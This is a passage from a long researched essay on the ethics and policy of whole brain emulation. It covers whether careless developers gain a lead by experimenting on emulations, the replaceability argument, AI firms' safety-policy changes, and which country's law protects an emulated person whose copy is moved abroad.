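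*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss. American authors contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, about the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years, and an early lag hardly shows in a total for the whole decade.

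Countries that restricted the research itself, by law or by strong custom, fell further behind. Vakili and colleagues put ten countries in this group, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Together they produced only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers. The 34 more permissive countries produced 54% of the human embryonic stem cell papers and 43% of the others. Withholding federal money set the United States back a few years, while the stricter limits cut the ten countries' share to less than half of what their other stem cell work would predict.

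The permissive countries that gained were not notably careless. Britain, which licenses each embryo research project, published 8% of the papers, second only to the United States. But some scientists tried to exploit the restrictions. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance made this a strategic field for them to enter.

American scientists also wrote papers on embryonic stem cells with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. If emulation researchers collaborated abroad in the same way, their home country would keep up partly because they helped with experiments it did not want to host.

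Japan made the field's most important later advance despite its restrictions. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells, which gave researchers a source of such cells that required no embryos. A restricted developer might get ahead by finding a similar alternative, but could not count on finding one.

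### Monkey research moves towards China

Experiments on monkeys are a closer parallel, because they help researchers learn how to map and model large brains. Nikos Logothetis, a director at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, Germany, studied perception in monkeys. In 2014 an animal rights group published footage that an infiltrator had shot in his laboratory. The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* reports that about 800 people protested outside the building and that he and his family received death threats. He announced in 2015 that he would stop using monkeys, and in 2020 that he was moving to China. According to *Prof. Dr. Nikos K. Logothetis*, a profile by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, he has co-directed a primate brain centre in Shanghai since 2021.

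Speaking of Research, which had campaigned for Nikos Logothetis, blames his move to China on harassment and the Max Planck Society's slow support. Its *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020) also says that inspectors found no serious violations and that a court dismissed the case against him. The account is partisan, but if it is right about the inspections, he was escaping public hostility more than a legal ban.

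Others went for practical reasons. In 2016 Li Xiao-Jiang, a geneticist at Emory University in Atlanta, said a research monkey cost $6,000 in the United States and $1,000 in China. Anna Wang Roe, a neuroscientist then at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, said that red tape drove her to China. She estimated that her team spent a quarter of its time recording how it gave each drug to its monkeys, which would make the same work take about a third longer. That delay is close to the lowest estimate of how much ethical limits would slow an emulation programme, and it was enough to make her close her American laboratory, though she also received a budget of $25 million over five years.

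China now leads a 25-year project to map marmoset, macaque and human brains. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) reports that Chinese scientists face fewer barriers to invasive work on living monkeys. The nine founding institutions come from China, Australia, Germany, Hungary, India, South Korea and Spain. American institutions stayed out because of political tension with China.

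The United States has been winding down some of its monkey research. The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026) reports that the CDC closed its primate programme and that the NIH approached one national centre about becoming an animal sanctuary. The remaining centres have flat budgets while China builds new facilities, according to The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026).

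This case fits the argument best of the historical cases, because ethical objections helped push a field towards a country with fewer restrictions. But cheap animals and generous funding would have attracted scientists anyway. It is also not clear that the animals are worse off, since by 2016 most of the new Chinese centres had or were seeking the main international accreditation for animal care. The project's leader, Mu-ming Poo, has promised to meet the ethical standards of every member country.

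### Why nobody has cloned a person

Scientists clone a mammal by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, then implanting the embryo that develops. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 began with 277 such eggs and got one lamb. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone since.

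Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but there have always been countries without a ban. The United States has no federal law against it, although the FDA says nobody may try it without the agency's permission. Some people have also been willing to try. If gaps in the law were enough for human cloning to happen, someone would probably have succeeded by now.

The technique's failures seem to matter more. Many cloned animals die before birth or soon after. The Chinese scientists who announced the first macaques cloned by Dolly's method in 2018 had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. A doctor with similar results in people would need many women, most of whom would miscarry or never become pregnant, and it would be hard to keep them all quiet. The reward would also be small, since a clone is no more able than the person it copies.

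Enhancement experiments on emulations would face neither obstacle. The team can delete a failed variant's file without any outsider noticing, and a successful variant may be worth a great deal.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

A careless developer that takes the lead still has to turn that lead into lasting power. Shulman expects it to do so through superorganisms, groups of copied emulations that accept deletion for the group's sake. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than Shulman thinks.

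Shulman treats values as something like a small file that a developer can install in every copy using almost no resources. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it so neatly. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also drift apart in their values, and finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources. He points out that values tend to be closely integrated within one organism's brain but less so across a family or a species, and that a team or a firm shares values more closely than a nation does.

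Resetting every copy to one template would prevent drift but make it harder to keep what different copies learn. If one copy spends a year learning to design chips and another spends it learning law, the developer cannot easily merge what they have learned, and would have to discard one copy's learning or keep the two as separate lines. The emulation that does best on average may also be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson adds that selecting for extreme loyalty might reduce mental agility, since evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams.

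He thinks property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the benefits that Shulman attributes to shared values. Before a copy is made, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and stop when it can no longer pay for its computing. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them.

Hanson's argument is a good reply to the prediction that one superorganism will take over the world. It helps a careful developer less, because his contracts also let copies end when their money runs out. A developer that refused to delete copies, or kept paying for those that could not support themselves, would still have higher costs than one that used such contracts. Hanson also says little about enhancement experiments, which Shulman expected to matter more than resetting copies.

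### Theft

A careful developer could also lose its lead in a single theft. Whoever copies an emulation's saved file gets the result of every improvement made so far. At 3 to 5 petabytes, the file would take about a month or more to send over a 10-gigabit connection, so a competent security team should notice. An insider could instead copy it onto 100 to 200 large hard drives and take them out of the building. The thief would still need at least 10,000 high-end chips to run the emulation, which rules out ordinary criminals but not a rival company or a government.

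The stolen emulation might refuse to cooperate, but the thief could repeatedly restart it from the saved file, each time with a new story about where it was. The emulation would have trouble telling its developer from a thief that controlled everything it saw and heard.

If emulations are easy to steal, a careful developer can hardly stay ahead. A careless developer can steal the careful developer's best emulation, develop it further without limits, and steal the next one whenever it is better than its own. The careful developer can't do the same without running a stolen person. But careless developers can also steal from each other, so easy theft makes it harder for any one of them to keep the lead.

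Eckersley and Sandberg were concerned about the theft of computing power. They thought emulation looked fairly safe if owners could protect their processors, but expected it to destabilise international politics if attackers could easily take them over. Stolen processors would help a careless developer most, because it lacks the capacity to run more variants.

They also tentatively favour developing emulation in the open, as long as computers are secure. Openness would stop any developer from building a long secret lead, but it would also give a careless developer the careful developers' results. The careless developer is less likely to publish in return, because its results would reveal how it got them.

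### Partial emulations and AI companies

The developer that gains most may not be working on emulations. Long before a team can emulate a whole person, it will have partial emulations, such as an accurate model of one kind of neuron, a patch of cortex, or the rules by which the brain learns. Critics of emulation research argued in 2026 that AI companies would use these first, because their business is turning pieces of intelligence into products. Flourish, a company reported to have $500 million in funding, already has neuroscientists looking for the brain's "core algorithm". Secrecy would probably fail over a long project, since staff change jobs and even the news that a method works is useful to others.

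Gaps in the data add to the problem. A team that cannot measure some process in the brain can use machine learning to train that part of the model until the whole performs well. This does more to make the model capable than to make it human, so a team in a hurry may end up with an AI system that has a few parts copied from human brains.

The critics admit that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but think this is because neuroscience has not advanced far enough. Others share the worry but think the risk depends on what a project discovers. A wiring diagram alone may add little to what many small studies have already published, but the learning rules of the cortex could matter a great deal. On this view, enhancement experiments would be among the riskier kinds of research, because a team that alters learning rules and tests the results is finding out which ones work best.

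An AI company that used results from emulation research would not be bound by limits on experimenting with emulations, since it would have none. It could take the lead while emulation developers, careful and careless alike, did the expensive research.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also judges that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work. Current costs support this view, since an hour of an emulation's work takes about $8,000 of computing. A careless developer that won the race today would therefore have an emulation that was very expensive to run.

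### When the careless developer does win

The careless developer is likely to take and keep the lead only if several things are true together.

- **The delay exceeds the head start.** This is likely only if useful alterations are rare, tests are short and every cycle needs a new review.
- **The improvements last.** The altered emulations have to do valuable work for long enough to matter before hidden damage shows.
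- **The developer has the means.** It needs tens of thousands of chips, whether it buys or steals them, and a government that leaves it alone.
- **Others can't catch up.** Its advantage has to grow faster than rivals can copy, buy or steal it.
- **Other AI can't do the same work more cheaply.** At present it can, and emulations would have to become far cheaper to change that.

An emulation lead would matter most if governments had halted other advanced AI worldwide, but such a halt is hard to combine with the premise that no rule binds every developer. To enforce a halt, governments would have to inspect large data centres, the only places where anyone could run many human emulations. The same inspectors could check whether developers were respecting ethical limits on emulation.

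Governments could exempt emulations from the halt on other AI because emulations are copies of people, yet leave experiments on them unregulated because they are software. Careless developers would then face no competition from other AI and no inspections, and Shulman's argument would be at its strongest.

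## Whether a careless rival is a reason to loosen one's own limits

A careful developer that hears of a careless rival may consider dropping some of its own limits. Its managers could reason as follows:

1. The rival will run cruel experiments on emulations whatever we do.
2. Running some ourselves therefore adds no harm.
3. It does some good, because we would use the lead better than the rival would.
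4. So we may run them.

People have defended weapons research and arms sales to apartheid South Africa in much the same way, and American officials reasoned similarly when they took Unit 731's data partly to keep it from the Soviet Union. Writers on career choice call this the replaceability argument.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would push the research along faster.

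A utilitarian judges an act only by the happiness and suffering that follow from it. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job, and would find the answer obvious. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does.

Williams objected that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he must set that commitment aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so has better consequences, he becomes a channel for their aims, which Williams called an attack on his integrity. The objection does not rest on George's bad feelings, which a utilitarian could count and find to weigh little. Williams concluded that George would be wrong to accept.

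Williams was less sure about a second case. Jim, a botanist, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives in a South American town. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but that anyone who found this obvious had missed something. If Jim refuses, the soldiers are still the ones who kill the captives, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

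The careful developer's position is closer to George's than to Jim's. The captives beg Jim to accept, and the man he shoots would have died anyway. But none of the subjects in the rival's laboratory are asking the careful developer to experiment on someone else.

A company doesn't have a life built around its convictions, so the integrity objection applies mainly to the staff who would run the tests. But a company can make promises, and a rival's cruelty does not release it from them. The developer's volunteers agreed to be scanned under the limits it announced, and they cannot withdraw and return to their old lives, because the scan destroyed their brains.

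### Glover's answer

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he could not simply reject this excuse, but he noticed that a contract killer or a gas chamber guard could use it equally well.

His solution was to look for consequences that the weapons scientist overlooks. A scientist who refuses the job can choose more useful research. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons work among his colleagues and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works slowly on purpose, he has to lie every day and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

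Glover admitted that these effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. He described a scientist in nearly the same position as George, with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work, who might be right to accept the job.

He also thought Williams's position could become self-indulgent, because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He recalled a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a burning lake with an onion she had once given to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

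Williams and Glover would probably disagree less about an emulation developer than about George. Williams dismissed the effect of George's example on others because George was not a public figure. Glover said that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Very few organisations could afford to run a human emulation, so they would all be watching one another, and a developer that dropped its limits would set an example for the rest.

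### The harms add up

George's laboratory has only one vacancy, so if he fills it, the keener man cannot. A careful developer's enhancement programme does not displace a rival's. If the rival tests 10,000 variants without limits and the careful developer then does the same with 100, a total of 10,100 variants have been tested without limits.

Dismissing a hundred as trivial beside 10,000 is the same mistake as thinking that a gift to famine relief is pointless because the famine will continue. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of Glover's paper for students, says that saving one person certainly matters to that person.

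Some harms are spread so thinly that no victim notices any one contribution. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave believing none of them has harmed anyone, though the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total, or one lunch. Likewise, a developer that slightly weakens the standards other laboratories keep is responsible for its share of what follows, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to it.

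In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) defends the replaceability argument, but not for cases like this. He considers an engineer who takes a petrochemical job that someone else would have taken, causes no more pollution than the other person would have, and gives much of the salary to charity, so nobody is worse off. When taking the job changes who gets hurt, MacAskill also requires that the harm be an unintended side effect and that the good exceed it by a wide margin. He doubts that anyone may cause 100 civilian deaths, even as a side effect, to save 101 other civilians. He rules out work such as contract killing altogether.

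The careful developer has to meet this stricter standard because its variants are not the rival's. It could call the damage from a failed alteration a side effect, since it hoped the alteration would work, but deleting a variant or refusing to let one stop would be deliberate.

A developer might reply that its variants would not exist without the experiments, so it makes none of them worse off unless their lives are not worth living. But the rival could use the same defence, so a developer that accepts it can hardly cite the rival's cruelty as a reason to loosen its own limits.

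The careful developer might still displace some of the rival's experiments. High-end chips are scarce, and the rival can't use the ones the careful developer has rented. But that is a reason to rent chips, not to loosen the limits on using them. The careful developer might do better by finding an improvement first and licensing it. If the rival would have tested 1,000 variants to find it and the careful developer needs only 200, there are 800 fewer subjects. This works only if the rival then stops searching, and it might move on to the next improvement.

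### The rival may not do it

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that did most to popularise the replaceability argument, later backed away from the simple version. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologises for the organisation's having sometimes used the argument as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Employers may leave a post empty or hire someone less able, so nobody knows how much of the harm would have happened anyway. Even if half of it would have, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". A careless emulation developer's progress is even harder to predict, because it could run out of money or chips, or its government could stop it.

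AI companies have already had to decide how much their rivals' conduct should affect their own limits. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update yet to the company's safety policy. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not happened yet.

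That reasoning is about catastrophes, which threaten everyone no matter who causes them. If four developers out of five are reckless, the fifth's caution does little to protect the world. Ethical limits on emulations work differently, because a laboratory that treats its 50 variants well protects those 50 completely, however many its rival mistreats.

Anthropic has also shown that a company can hold back without having promised to. In November 2026 it delayed its next model by six weeks to improve security, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to wait longer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons and six weeks is not long, but investors evidently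 did not see the delay as a disaster. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to slow down, though Anthropic's delay may not be the reason.

### Two developers with the same excuse

The rival can make the replaceability argument too. Suppose developers A and B start at the same point, and each needs 50 cycles. Based on the figures for a 30-day test, a cycle takes 13 days with ethical limits and 10 without. Suppose also that each cycle without the limits harms five variants that the limits would have protected.

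| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | Both finish in 650 days; no extra variants harmed | B finishes 150 days ahead; 250 harmed |
| A drops its limits | A finishes 150 days ahead; 250 harmed | Both finish in 500 days; 500 harmed |

A's managers see that dropping the limits helps A whatever B does, since A either gets ahead or avoids falling behind. B's managers see the same thing, so both drop their limits and neither gains a lead. They finish five months sooner, which could matter if the improved emulations had urgent work to do, but the reason for dropping the limits was to get a lead over someone worse.

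At the start, A and B were equally careful, so it made little difference to emulations which of them finished first, and the third step of the argument was false. It started to look true when each developer expected the other to loosen its limits, and each then confirmed the other's fears by loosening its own. Unlike the teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, neither developer risked its own project by loosening, so neither had that reason to hold back.

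Developers can also react before the race is over. If A drops its limits and B follows 60 days later, A has completed six cycles by then to B's 4.6, so it gains about two weeks instead of 150 days. The two developers together harm about 480 variants.

Developer A could keep its full advantage by hiding its experiments. Glover accepted that some acts are right only if they stay secret, and quoted the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that people who believe this should keep the belief secret too. But a developer that hides its experiments has to deceive or dismiss its outside reviewers, and then it has no evidence to show anyone that it is still the careful one.

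The trouble with A's plan is that B would actually respond. Glover called effects that feed on themselves in this way spirals, and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and causes more sales. He warned that it is often impossible to tell in advance where a spiral will start. This argument does not rely on asking "what if everyone did it?", a moral test that Glover thought failed. He argued that once the description of the act includes everything relevant, such as the fact that refusing would change nothing, the test gives the same answer as asking about one person.

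A whole industry can do great harm even if each member can truthfully say that someone else would have taken their place. A critic of MacAskill wrote on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog that the people who worked in mortgage securitisation would together have to give more to charity than they had ever earned to undo the damage they caused.

### When a small relaxation might be justified

Suppose a careful developer has a 200-day head start on a rival that really is careless. The careful developer's rules require a new review for every cycle, so 50 cycles with 30-day tests take it 1,950 days, while the rival needs 500. If the review board approved ten cycles at a time, the careful developer would need 650 days and finish 50 days ahead. The volunteers agree to the change, and any variant can still stop. Keeping the old rule would give the lead to a developer that deletes thousands of variants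 without asking any of them, and Glover's story of the onion would seem to apply.

If the extra reviews protect nobody, the developer should drop them even if it has no rivals. The rival matters only if dropping them would harm someone. Suppose that with fewer reviews, one extra variant per cycle has a bad week before anyone intervenes, which adds up to 50 bad weeks over the whole programme. The subjects accepted that risk, and the harm could well be justified if the careful developer's lead spared thousands of others.

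A developer that loosens its limits also risks destroying its own reason for wanting to win. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". The same is true of emulations, so a careful developer's lead is worth only as much as the difference between its conduct and its rival's. Suppose loosening raises the developer's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. If loosening also shrinks that difference by more than a fifth, the expected benefit falls, even before counting the harm to the developer's own subjects.

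OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, so this clause may since have changed.

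These conditions are a good start for emulations. They respond to what a rival has done, not to what someone fears it will do, and the public admission rules out secret loosening. An emulation developer would have to show several more things:

- The relaxation changes who finishes first. A developer two years ahead doesn't need it, and one ten years behind gains nothing from it.
- The lead would reduce the harm to the rival's subjects, for example because customers would stop buying from the rival.
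- Everyone affected has agreed, including volunteers who joined under the old rules, and variants can still stop.
- The rival is unlikely to respond by loosening further.
- The relaxation ends on a fixed date, so the next one needs its own case.

An outside board should judge these points, since the developer has an interest in the answer. Most real proposals would probably fail on the second or fourth point, because both depend on predicting what a rival will do.

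A lead can also be a reason for stricter limits. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risks are contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also promises to match rivals that have strong safety measures. An emulation developer could treat its lead the same way. In the example above, it would finish 50 days before its rival, enough time for one more 29-day review.

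## Which law protects an emulated person whose copy is moved abroad

A developer can apply its limits only to the emulations it controls. If someone sends a copy abroad, that copy may lose every protection the developer promised.

The short story *Lena* (2021), by the British writer Sam Hughes (qntm), describes this kind of loss of control. It is written as an encyclopedia article about Miguel Acevedo, whose brain scan was the first to run successfully as an emulation. At first nobody could copy the scan without his permission. Then people began sharing it anyway, American courts ruled that he had no right to control its use, and users put huge numbers of copies to work. Acevedo came to want them all deleted. By the date of the article, the copies have lived more than 150 billion years in total.

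Suppose instead that the country where Acevedo was scanned treats emulations as persons, and a developer there sends a copy of him to a second country, where an emulation is software that its owner may run, alter or delete. The owner could legally delete him there without his consent, which would be a killing in the home country.

No country yet treats emulations as persons. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and these might cover emulations too. A home country that protects emulated people is therefore still hypothetical, and most real countries resemble the host country.

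### Grounds for claiming the case

A country may pass laws about conduct abroad, but it can't enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case (1927), a French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer when the steamer reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed the trial. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, so the home country's police can't fetch the copy from a foreign data centre. They can arrest people and seize assets at home, if the country has a recognised connection with the case. In 1935 scholars at Harvard sorted these connections into five types, and lawyers still use their list.

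The most common basis for jurisdiction is territory. A country can punish offences committed inside its borders, and many countries also claim jurisdiction over offences that only begin or end there. If the developer's staff made the copy and started the transfer at home, the home country has a strong case against them for the transfer. It has a weaker claim over later experiments in the host country, unless someone is directing them from home.

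Jurisdiction can also be based on the offender's nationality, so home-country citizens who experiment on the copy abroad could face trial when they return. A developer can avoid this by hiring local staff or selling the copy to a local firm.

Some countries also claim jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad against their nationals. French criminal law covers any serious crime against a French victim anywhere in the world, and any lesser offence that carries a prison sentence. For the lesser offences, prosecutors first need a complaint from the victim or the victim's legal successors, or a report from the foreign authorities. A copy in a sealed simulation couldn't file a complaint, but the Acevedo who is still at home might try to file one for him.

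Under the protective ground, a state may punish foreigners abroad who threaten its security or basic functions, for example by forging its currency. This would apply if Acevedo had been a weapons engineer and the copy remembered his work. But the state's aim would be to protect its secrets, which it could do just as well by deleting the copy as by bringing him home.

Finally, under universal jurisdiction, any country may try a few crimes, such as piracy and war crimes, no matter who committed them or where. This would give the copy the strongest protection, because the people who mistreated him could not travel safely. However, countries accept universal jurisdiction only for crimes that nearly all of them condemn, and many would not agree that an emulation can be a victim. Torture usually qualifies, but the UN treaty against it covers only pain that officials inflict or allow. A host government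 that licensed the laboratory might therefore be responsible, but a private laboratory working in secret probably would not be.

For now, territory and the offender's nationality are the most useful grounds for jurisdiction. They depend on where the developer's staff were and which passports they hold, so the home country can use them without settling the copy's nationality.

### Whether a copy inherits nationality

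Each state decides who its nationals are. Most people get their nationality from their place of birth or their parents, and others acquire it later, but no country has a rule for copies of emulated people.

One approach treats the emulation as the same person. Bostrom and Shulman hold that emulation can be a form of survival, like waking from a coma. On that view, Acevedo's emulation would keep his nationality. But a second copy has the same memories and could make the same claim. A state that holds that only one of them can be the original Acevedo would have no basis for choosing between them.

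Another approach is to treat each copy as a new person born where it first runs. The exported copy would then be a native of the host country, which doesn't consider him a person, so he would have no nationality. A developer could also choose a copy's nationality by choosing where to first run it.

Descent seems a better model. Many countries give citizenship to a citizen's child even if the child is born abroad, and a copy could receive the original's nationality in the same way. This works wherever the copy is started, and nobody has to decide whether the copy is the same person as the original.

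A copy could have the right to his country's protection without the right to vote. American Samoans, for example, are US nationals but not citizens, so they can carry US passports but can't vote for president. Separating protection from the vote would address the objection that a developer could create a million voters in a week. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them.

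The host country may not recognise this nationality. In the *Nottebohm* case (1955), the International Court of Justice let Guatemala disregard the Liechtenstein citizenship of a German who had lived in Guatemala for decades and had little connection with Liechtenstein. The copy would have a stronger case, because he remembers a whole life in his home country. Any variant that the host's laboratory made from him would also have a stronger case, unless the laboratory had removed those memories.

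### Where an emulation is

An emulation that fills 10,000 or more chips will usually run in one building, but a developer could perhaps run its two halves in different countries at human speed. Signals between the two halves of a brain take very roughly 10 milliseconds, and light in an optical fibre travels about 2,000 kilometres in that time. At five times human speed, the halves of the emulation would have to be within about 400 kilometres of each other.

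It would be simpler to move the whole emulation between data centres as electricity prices change, with backups in several other countries. Bostrom and Shulman see nothing wrong with such moves if the emulation consents, but its legal status could change several times a week. If countries claimed jurisdiction over every emulation with a necessary part on their soil, the home country could protect one that was running half abroad, but the host country could use the same rule to claim it as property.

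American law has faced a version of this problem with email. In 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a suspect in a drugs case. Microsoft had stored them in Dublin and refused to hand them over, although its staff in the United States could retrieve them. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, reasoning that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where the company would collect the data. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 before the Supreme Court could decide the case, and the Court then dismissed the case as moot. The act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it.

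A rule based on control would help the copy. A home-country court could order the developer to stop the experiments and bring him back, and could imprison its managers if they refused, without sending police into the host country. But the court could do this only while the developer controlled the file, so the developer could escape the rule by quickly selling the file to a local firm.

The same rule could work against emulations. A country that treats them as property could order a company based there to retrieve one from a country that treats it as a person. The protective country would need a law forbidding the company to comply, and the company would then have to break one country's law or the other's. The CLOUD Act allows a company to challenge some orders that conflict with foreign law, but mainly when the foreign government has an agreement with the United States.

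### Stopping the ship, and refusing to send

James Somerset's case began with an attempt to move him to a place with worse law. According to *Somerset v. Stewart*, the report of the 1772 King's Bench hearing, Charles Stewart held Somerset as a slave in Virginia and brought him to England. When Somerset left and refused to serve him, Stewart had him seized and put on a ship in the Thames, to be sold in Jamaica. A court ordered the captain to justify holding him.

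Alleyne, one of Somerset's lawyers, argued that slavery was a "municipal" relation, unlike the natural one between parent and child. He meant that it existed only under a particular country's law and lapsed when the slave entered a country without such a law. Stewart's side replied that no English law forbade slavery, and warned of the cost to owners.

The judge, Lord Mansfield, freed Somerset. In the extract on House Divided, a Dickinson College history site, he called slavery "so odious" that only positive law, meaning law expressly made, could support it. *Somerset*, an article on the case, quotes him as saying that detaining a man to sell him abroad was "so high an act of dominion" that it was lawful only if the law of the place where it happened recognised it.

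Lincoln's Inn, a London society of barristers, points out that Mansfield decided only whether a master could detain a slave in England and ship him back, a narrower ruling than its reputation suggests. It adds that Capel Lofft, who wrote the most widely read report of the case, campaigned against slavery and made the ruling sound more radical than Mansfield intended.

By Alleyne's reasoning, a copy of Acevedo that arrived in the home country from the host country would be free, but no owner would bring him there. Freedom gained by entering a country may also be lost on leaving it. In *The Slave, Grace* (1827), an English judge ruled that a woman who had lived in England became a slave again when she returned to Antigua.

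An emulation would not benefit from Mansfield's presumption either. Nobody in court denied that Somerset was a man, so the absence of a law permitting slavery was enough to free him. Software is already property under ordinary law, so an emulation would remain property unless a new law changed its status.

The more useful lesson is that the court could help Somerset because the ship was still in the river. Sending an emulation's file abroad would take about a month, which would give a judge time to stop the transfer, but someone carrying the file on hard drives would need only a day.

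Two centuries later, the European Court of Human Rights' *Soering case* (1989) concerned a government's duty to a person it plans to send abroad. Jens Soering, a German held in Britain, was wanted in Virginia for two murders. He argued that years on death row there would be inhuman treatment. Britain replied that it was not responsible for what another country did. The court disagreed, because Britain's own decision would expose him to the danger. It held that a state may not extradite a person if there are substantial grounds to believe he faces a real risk of torture or of inhuman or degrading treatment. Britain extradited him in 1990, after the United States gave assurances that he would not face the death penalty.

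*Soering* concerns decisions by governments, whereas a company would be exporting the copy. But if the home country required an export licence for every emulation, an official would have to approve each transfer, and a court could review that decision under the *Soering* standard. The standard would stop moves to places where severe suffering was likely, but not every move to a country with weaker rules, because the judges said that conditions abroad need not match every European safeguard.

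A host government might offer assurances about how the copy would be treated. In *Soering*, Germany told the court that it would not have accepted the first assurance Britain received from the United States. With emulations, even a firm promise would be hard to check. Diplomats can visit a prisoner, but a laboratory could show them one well-treated copy while it mistreated fifty others.

### Suing in the developer's own country

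After the Trovan trial in Kano, Nigerian families sued Pfizer in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring claims in American federal courts for violations of international law. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the claim in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009). According to *Second Circuit Rules on Customary International Law and ATS* (2009), the judges required a rule of international law to be universal and obligatory, definite in content, and of mutual concern to nations.

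The judges found that the ban on medical experiments without consent passed the test. According to a case summary by CRIN, a children's rights organisation, they reasoned that the Nuremberg Code, written after the trial of Nazi doctors, showed the rule was universal. They also noted that the families alleged a knowing and purposeful breach, far more than one missed consent form, and that such conduct could damage cooperation between the two countries. Judge Wesley dissented, arguing that the rule bound governments and not private companies.

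*Abdullahi* looked like a promising precedent for an emulation, because the families sued over research that a company had planned at home and carried out abroad. Two later Supreme Court rulings removed that hope. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch* (2013), Nigerians accused foreign oil companies of helping Nigeria's government commit abuses. The Court held that the statute does not cover violations outside the United States, and that "mere corporate presence" in the country does not change this. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), Malians who said they had been child slaves on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire sued American companies that bought the cocoa. The Court ruled that general business decisions made in the United States were not enough to bring a claim under the statute either.

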